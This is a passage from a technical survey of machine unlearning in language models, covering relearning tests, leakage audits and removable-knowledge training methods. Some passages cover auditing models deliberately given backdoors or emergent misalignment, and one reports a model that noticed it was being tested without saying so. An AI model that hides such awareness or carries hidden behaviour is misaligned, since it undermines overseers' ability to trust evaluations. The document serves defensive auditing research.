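The retraining could not have taught the model the held-out facts, so if the model gets many more of them right than it would by chance, they must have been in its weights already. Retraining can bring them back because most unlearning methods suppress all the facts in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for some tends to undo it for the others.

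Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from its original training: the years of 20th-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects, and questions from WMDP. They cut 3,260 WMDP questions down to 785 because many shared information or tested skills. For unlearning they used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and they kept the loss of other knowledge to 5% or less. The unlearning text consisted of plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. They then calculated

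recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Retraining the original model as well makes the comparison fairer, since practice with the question format could improve any model's score. Recovery was at least 88% for every method. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates. It also restored the knowledge in a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make such retraining difficult.

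### Two checks on the test

Deeb and Roger used random birth years for invented people so that retraining on some of the facts wouldn't teach a model the held-out ones. A model that had never learned any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out people after retraining on the others, compared with 25% by chance, so the retraining taught it very little about them.

They also ran the test on a model that certainly still held the facts. They trained the invented birth years into the first half of its layers, then froze that half and used the second half to suppress them. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%. After they retrained the model on other people's birth years, it rose to 83%, so the test can detect knowledge that a model still holds.

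The results were different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years and then made it unlearn them without freezing any layers. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birth years would score about the same, so these two methods may well have removed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes the change easier to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts, and the result was sensitive to small mistakes in it. In an earlier version, where a few invented people shared a name, retraining did seem to bring the birth years back.

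If the explanation is right, many unlearning studies overstate how well their methods work, because they teach the model invented facts late in training and then remove them. TOFU and LACUNA both add their facts after the model's main training. A method that passes a test on such facts should also have to pass one on facts the model learned in pretraining.

Failing this test is strong evidence that a model kept the knowledge, but a model could also pass without having lost it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also needs many unrelated facts, so it cannot check whether a skill such as programming was removed. A request to erase one person's address supplies only one fact, but an auditor could retrain the model on addresses that other people have asked the developer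 to remove, then test whether it recalls this one.

### Calculating how much came back

The recovery figure depends on how an auditor treats guesses. In this invented case, a model answers four-option questions, so guessing would get 25% right:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80% |
| After unlearning | 27% |
| After retraining on other facts | 70% |

Suppose the original model also stays at 80% after the same retraining. The raw ratio that Deeb and Roger use is

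70 / 80 = 0.875, or about 88%.

Subtracting chance from both numbers gives

(70 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 45 / 55, or about 82%.

The second figure is a better estimate of how much knowledge returned. If a model recalls a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is *s* + 0.25(1 − *s*). An accuracy of 80% then means that it recalls 73% of the answers, and 70% means that it recalls 60%. Dividing 60 by 73 gives the same 82%. Under the raw ratio, a model that had lost everything would still score 25 / 80, or 31%.

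After unlearning, the model scores only 2 points above chance, a difference too small to distinguish from guessing with 157 questions. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their results at up to 5.5 points, so the 70% could be anywhere from 64.5% to 75.5%, which would mean that between 72% and 92% of the knowledge returned.

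### Comparing with a model that never knew

A reference model retrained without the facts provides a baseline for every test that takes less compute than retraining. It shows how many answers a model can guess, how highly a model ranks a right answer it never learned, and how long it takes to learn the facts from scratch. If the audited model does better than the reference on any of these, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. If it matches the reference on all of them, the developer has a strong case that the knowledge is gone.

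The comparison still depends on what the auditor measures. A model trained with SimNPO matched the reference almost perfectly on forget quality but revealed information it was meant to have forgotten when the questions were varied. With 40 questions, the statistical test behind forget quality also detects only large differences. At the usual 5% level, the two sets of scores would have to differ by about 30 percentage points at their widest gap.

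Cost is the bigger obstacle, because few researchers can afford to repeat a model's pretraining. The strictest test is therefore mostly limited to facts added by fine-tuning, which may be the easiest to remove.

A reference model would also show what a model has lost by mistake, although the original model is usually enough for that. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) generated harmless questions to look for such losses, which standard benchmarks had missed. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of the questions, even though the original model could answer them. Because the questions were meant to find weak spots, the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would get such replies.

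### Models that use tools

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which search databases and call other programs before they answer. An agent can reveal a secret during this work even if its final answer doesn't contain it. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a secret as leaked if it appears in any of six places: the model's written reasoning, the requests it sends to tools, the results that come back, the documents it retrieves, its answer, and a summary it writes when asked.

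One study tested an agent with invented personal data, putting each secret in only one source, either the weights, the prompt or a document store. When the secret was in the prompt or the document store, the agent leaked it on 22–86% of queries. TOFU and another standard benchmark would have reported no leak, because they test only what is in the weights. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer, but the full date still appeared in a database search result.

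Those percentages show that a company has to erase personal data from its documents and prompts as well as from its model. They are not evidence against unlearning, which can't delete anything from a database. Whether a leak in a search result does harm depends on who can read the agent's records.

The results for secrets in the weights are more relevant to unlearning. Yu and colleagues tested 20 published methods that change weights, and none demonstrably removed the secret. With some methods, the agent still revealed the secret when asked directly. Others made the agent unusable or failed to match a retrained reference model. One method that trains the model to refuse resisted the questioning, but the researchers could not verify that the secret was gone. The best method also varied among the models they tested, so a developer can't rely on a ranking made with a different model. The six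 checks require only the agent's complete records, so an auditor doesn't need the weights.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

Some audits concern models that nobody has tried to change. When Lukasz Olejnik asked OpenAI what data it held about him, ChatGPT's answers could not have established the full answer, because a model may store facts that never appear in its output.

Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and calculated

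knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

The researchers scored the answers twice, once using the probabilities the model gives them and once using a probe that reads the model's internal states. Suppose a question has two wordings of the correct answer and five wrong answers, which makes ten pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the probabilities rank the correct answer higher in six pairs and the probe does so in nine, the model's external knowledge is 0.6 and its internal knowledge is 0.9.

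Across three open models, the internal measure was 40% higher on average. In some cases the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Part of the gap may come from the probe, which learns from labelled examples and could become good at spotting implausible answers. The method also needs candidate answers to rank. An auditor with access to the weights could use it to help confirm that a model holds an address they already have, but not to list everything the model holds about a person.

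*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which turns a model's internal states into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an internal vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it. An auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. But the training rewards reconstruction, not truth, so the descriptions can contain errors, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. The approach also requires access to the model's internal states, which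 outsiders have only for open models.

### Detecting an edited fact

Anyone can edit a downloaded model and publish the result under a similar name, so users may want to know whether somebody has changed a model's facts. An auditor who has both the original and the edited model can easily find a ROME edit. The difference between the two weight matrices is one column times one row, so every row of the difference is a multiple of the same vector, *C*⁻¹*k*∗. Multiplying that vector by *C* gives the direction of *k*∗, the key of the edited subject.

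In the two-dimensional ROME example, the change to the weights had the rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0), and *C* had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying the entries of the first row by 4 and 1 gives (1.6, 1.6), which points in the same direction as the subject's key, (1, 1). In a real model, the auditor could run many names through the edited layer and see whose key matches. Baser and colleagues list a published method, KSTER, that also finds the edited subject from the difference between the weights. If thousands of facts were edited at once, the subjects would be harder to identify because the edit mixes their keys.

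Usually, though, the original version isn't available, especially if a developer made the edit to comply with a deletion request. Some methods instead train comparison models with and without the data in question, which takes a lot of computing power and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. A method by Baser and colleagues needs only the published model's weights, and it detected changed facts with an F1 score of 84.2%. An auditor would get about that score by finding 84 of 100 edited facts and raising 16 false alarms. The old answer was among the method's top five guesses 74.5% of the time.

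A regulator could use such tools to check whether a company has handled a deletion request properly. But the tools can also harm the person who made the request. Mou, Deepak and colleagues point out in *FUMA* that someone may be able to work out which subjects a developer deliberately removed, even if the information itself can't be recovered. That would reveal that the person's data had been in the training text.

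### Finding out what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning can also give a model behaviour that its developer doesn't know about or doesn't disclose. Most of the model's billions of weights do much the same as before, so an auditor can concentrate on what changed instead of trying to read them all. Anthropic compares this to reviewing a software update, where programmers use a "diff" tool to see only the lines that changed.

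The changes from fine-tuning can be easy to see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. The states differ even on the first few words of random text. When the researchers added this difference to the model's internal states, the model wrote text similar to the fine-tuning data. An auditor could therefore learn what a model was fine-tuned on without seeing the data or guessing what would trigger the trained behaviour.

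Shone and Dunlap compare the original model with the fine-tuned one neuron by neuron. They choose neurons by what activates them and which words they promote, then check how each one differs between the two models. They applied this to models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and that fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. A neuron's earlier role may therefore help predict what the new training does with it.

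Both comparisons need the weights of the original model and the fine-tuned one. They will probably work less well on a commercial assistant, whose fine-tuning covers so many subjects that a hidden behaviour would be one change among thousands. They also can't reveal anything the original model already knew, because that knowledge is the same in both versions.

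## Training a model so that knowledge can be taken out later

Ordinary training doesn't control which weights store a fact, so anyone who wants to remove the fact later has to find it first. A developer who controls the training can avoid this search by choosing in advance which weights will learn the fact. Researchers plant facts in known weights to test removal methods, but developers can also use this technique to remove knowledge. For example, a developer could confine knowledge of hazardous biology to one small part of the network and delete that part before releasing the model.

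### Sending updates to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by masking gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. For each token, the developer chooses a mask *m*, usually 1 or 0, for every neuron in certain layers. If a neuron's activation is *a*, the layer passes on

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the mask has no effect on the model's prediction. It affects only learning. Where *m* is 0, the token can't change the neuron's key.

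To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch, routing the marked tokens to those neurons. They then delete the added neurons and repair the damage with a short round of fine-tuning on other text.

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted it to forget the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering them out of the training data worked best. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing made the model forget more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. But the model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

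In a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed the model's general ability more than its knowledge of biology. After 32 steps of training on web text and a brief retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The remaining effect is small, but it extends beyond the 20 tokens, because the loss on biology was still 0.17 higher when they were excluded.

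### What happens to text without a label

Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and that number also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

A toy model shows why this could help with missing labels. Let *d* be what the dedicated neurons contribute to an answer and *r* what the rest of the network contributes, and suppose training raises them until *d* + *r* = 1. Labelled examples change only *d*, while unlabelled ones change both equally. If the labelled examples come first and raise *d* to 0.8, the unlabelled ones add the remaining 0.2, and training ends with *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1. If the two kinds of example alternate from the start, training ends with *d* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/3. Deleting the dedicated neurons leaves 10% of the total contribution in the first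 case and 33% in the second. With filtering, the model has no dedicated neurons and learns only from the unlabelled examples, which raise *r* to 1.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this more closely with an improved method, selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original masks still let marked text change the value vectors of ordinary neurons. SGTM instead blocks the updates to the weights themselves, in every layer, and treats three kinds of text differently:

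| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Dedicated weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the dedicated ones | All except the dedicated ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The second row prepares the model for losing its dedicated weights, because it regularly has to manage without them.

The researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Gradient measurements showed that Spanish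 text mainly changed the dedicated weights even without a mask, which supported the idea of absorption.

### Retraining, and what SGTM costs

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They added no false labels, but many articles labelled as medicine or chemistry also contain biology. They therefore compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data, a weak filter that left out only biology articles and a strict one that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

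They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal states. The table also shows how much less compute ordinary training would have needed to reach the same loss, as a percentage of each method's training compute.

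| Method | Cost on general topics | Cost on subjects close to biology | Retraining steps until biology returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 350 |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | 50 |

The filtered models did better on other topics because they spent the freed training time on more text about them. SGTM's clearest advantage is over the strict filter, since it resisted retraining equally well and kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, because it withstood 25 more steps of retraining but lost much more knowledge of related subjects.

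A model that is weaker overall might relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers retrained earlier versions of the filtered models that were no better at general topics than the SGTM model. In this comparison, the SGTM model needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially suppressed.

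One SGTM training run could in principle produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. In the main configuration, however, the complete model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masking lowered the penalty to 30% but made the deletion less thorough.

### Several removable modules

In 2026, Roland and colleagues tested a related design, GRAM, in models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds small modules to each MLP layer, one per subject. Their main test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half the time. Switching the four modules on and off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needs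 a separate run for each.

GRAM was about as good as filtering at both forgetting and retention when every text was labelled, and much better when only half were. With half labelled, the filtered model performed as well on the subjects it was supposed to have lost as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM model performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, so much of that knowledge was still there.

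The gap between models with and without the removed subjects widened as the models got larger, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. However, the two largest sizes had only one run each, and the retraining test used about half a million tokens, while the SGTM study used about 92 million biology tokens. A simpler design, in which the model is trained without the sensitive subjects and then frozen before a LoRA is added for each one, did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. Its main weakness was that the LoRAs interfered with one another when several were active.

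*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest uses of gradient routing so far, in models with 8 and 32 billion weights. But its experiments route updates into weights added to an already trained model, so they don't show whether gradient routing can control where a model of that size stores facts during pretraining.

### A set of neurons for every article

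With one module per subject, a newspaper can't have just one of its articles removed, and giving each of millions of articles its own module would make the model far too large. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) solves this by letting articles share neurons in different combinations. Its model, called a NULL, has a billion weights and was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons that are always available and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. The article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks, and only those sinks are available while the model processes that article.

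Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks, so two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks, and each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Facts specific to an article aren't labelled, but they settle in its sinks because those neurons suffer less interference. Suppose only one article gives a minor politician's birthday. Both the shared neurons and the article's sinks start to learn the date, but the other 6 million articles all keep changing the shared neurons, while only about one in 80 of them uses any given sink. The sinks therefore learn the date first. Once they supply it, no error remains to train the shared neurons on the date, and whatever those neurons had learned of it fades. A fact that appears in many articles is paired with different sinks each time, so only the shared neurons are trained on it consistently.

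To remove an article, the developer stops using its sinks. In the tests, the model used those of the most similar article instead. Ghosal and colleagues measured recall with a truth ratio, the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, with an adjustment for length. They compared the result with a retrained reference model:

- Facts that the reference model didn't know had a low truth ratio in the NULL too.
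- Facts found in only one article that the reference model could still work out remained available.
- Facts that several articles shared also remained.

Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to an ordinary model, damaged shared facts about as fast as the ones they were meant to remove.

In a second test, the researchers trained a NULL on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and gave the books their own set of sinks. With these sinks on, the model continued the first book's opening words with references to Hogwarts and Dudley, but with them off, it wrote about a city council. With the sinks off, it also predicted text from the books no better than a model that had never seen them, and prompts optimised to extract passages worked no better on it than on that model. When the researchers retrained both models on part of the books, the two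 learned the rest at the same rate, whereas an ordinary model unlearned with NPO recovered its knowledge of the books within ten steps. The NULL showed no measurable loss of general ability, averaging 56.0% on four standard tests compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

These are the closest matches to retraining of any method here that can remove a single document, but switching sinks off leaves their weights in place. Someone who downloads the model and knows how it picks sinks could enter the article's title and switch them back on. By the definition used here, that is suppression, although it would be adequate in a service where only the developer controls the switch. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer can set the sinks to zero permanently, but their tests don't cover this, and it would harm other articles. Each deletion removes 1/80 of the pool, so after 55 deletions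 only

(1 − 1/80)⁵⁵ ≈ 50%

of the sinks would remain. Permanent deletion seems practical for a few articles, but not for a steady stream of requests.

### Leaving the text out

The simplest option is never to train on the unwanted text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A more careful filter, used only in the last phase of training, passed such documents to a classifier, which took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

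They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid those other methods. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect attackers to find suitable text harder to get than computing power. Producing the WMDP texts and questions cost more than $200,000.

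Filtered models still answered biology questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding a method that scrambles a model's internal states on hazardous topics prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. Filtering also did little against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. This would reconcile their results with the finding that including some 4chan text in training made a model easier to steer away from toxicity.

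Filters also discard useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced this waste by filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In one version, the model reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, which is like gradient routing with the update discarded. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, the placeholder version made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with 30 times when they removed whole documents. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as after RMU. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical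 questions, perhaps because it only had to recognise words it had never learned to predict.

### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

All these designs must be chosen before training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from a finished model instead. They trained one small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only, then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the reference model on text in both languages. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can score perfectly on tests of its outputs and still have the knowledge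 in its weights.

A developer doesn't have a reference model to copy, but can suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method and train a new model on the suppressed model's outputs. The new model never receives what the old one withholds. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

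With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts from scratch. In between, the developer can use more compute to make the removed knowledge harder to relearn. At the strongest setting tested, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, but took 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the text.

That result comes from small models that learned Korean or arithmetic. On Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the method made relearning slower but lowered MMLU scores by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Developers often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

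### Keeping facts outside the weights

Another way to make facts removable is to keep them in a database. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models trained to look facts up rather than store them in their weights. Forgetting a fact then means deleting its entry, with no change to the weights. Ordinary retrieval doesn't allow this, because the model has already memorised many of the facts in the database. On TOFU, deleting entries achieved good forget quality without making the model less useful, whereas NPO did make it less useful. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports similar results for a newer version, and its tests with the database switched off indicate that much of the factual knowledge was stored outside the weights.

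A model can leak a lot despite good forget quality, so it is important to check whether it also memorised some of the facts it was supposed to look up. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) proposes deleting database entries and measuring separately what comes from the weights and what comes from the database. It is at least simple to verify that an entry has been deleted. A separate database could also control access to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a filtered model together with a database of the missing knowledge.

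### What the developer has to know in advance

A developer can route or filter only the data that someone has thought to label. Current filters cover fairly broad categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection of specific harms to future work. If a new kind of misuse outside virology becomes a concern after training, having a virology module doesn't make the model any easier to change.

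A developer using NULLs doesn't need a list of dangerous subjects but still has to choose the unit of removal. Many privacy requests won't match one of these units, and Ghosal and colleagues call such requests an open problem. If a person's address appears on 40 websites, a model that treats each page as a source will tend to learn the address in the shared neurons, so switching off one page won't remove it. A false accusation like the one against Arve Hjalmar Holmen may not come from any source that could be switched off.

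Some knowledge can't be separated from the rest of what a model knows. Much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if the overlap is too large, no method can cleanly remove the weapons knowledge while keeping the biology.

It is also unclear how well these designs would work in larger models or after fine-tuning. SGTM has worked in models with up to 254 million weights, NULLs at 1 billion and GRAM at 5 billion, all far smaller than leading commercial models. Roland and colleagues leave open what happens when developers fine-tune such a model into an assistant, as do Ghosal and colleagues. Fine-tuning could spread knowledge from the dedicated weights into the others, so that deleting the dedicated weights would no longer remove it.
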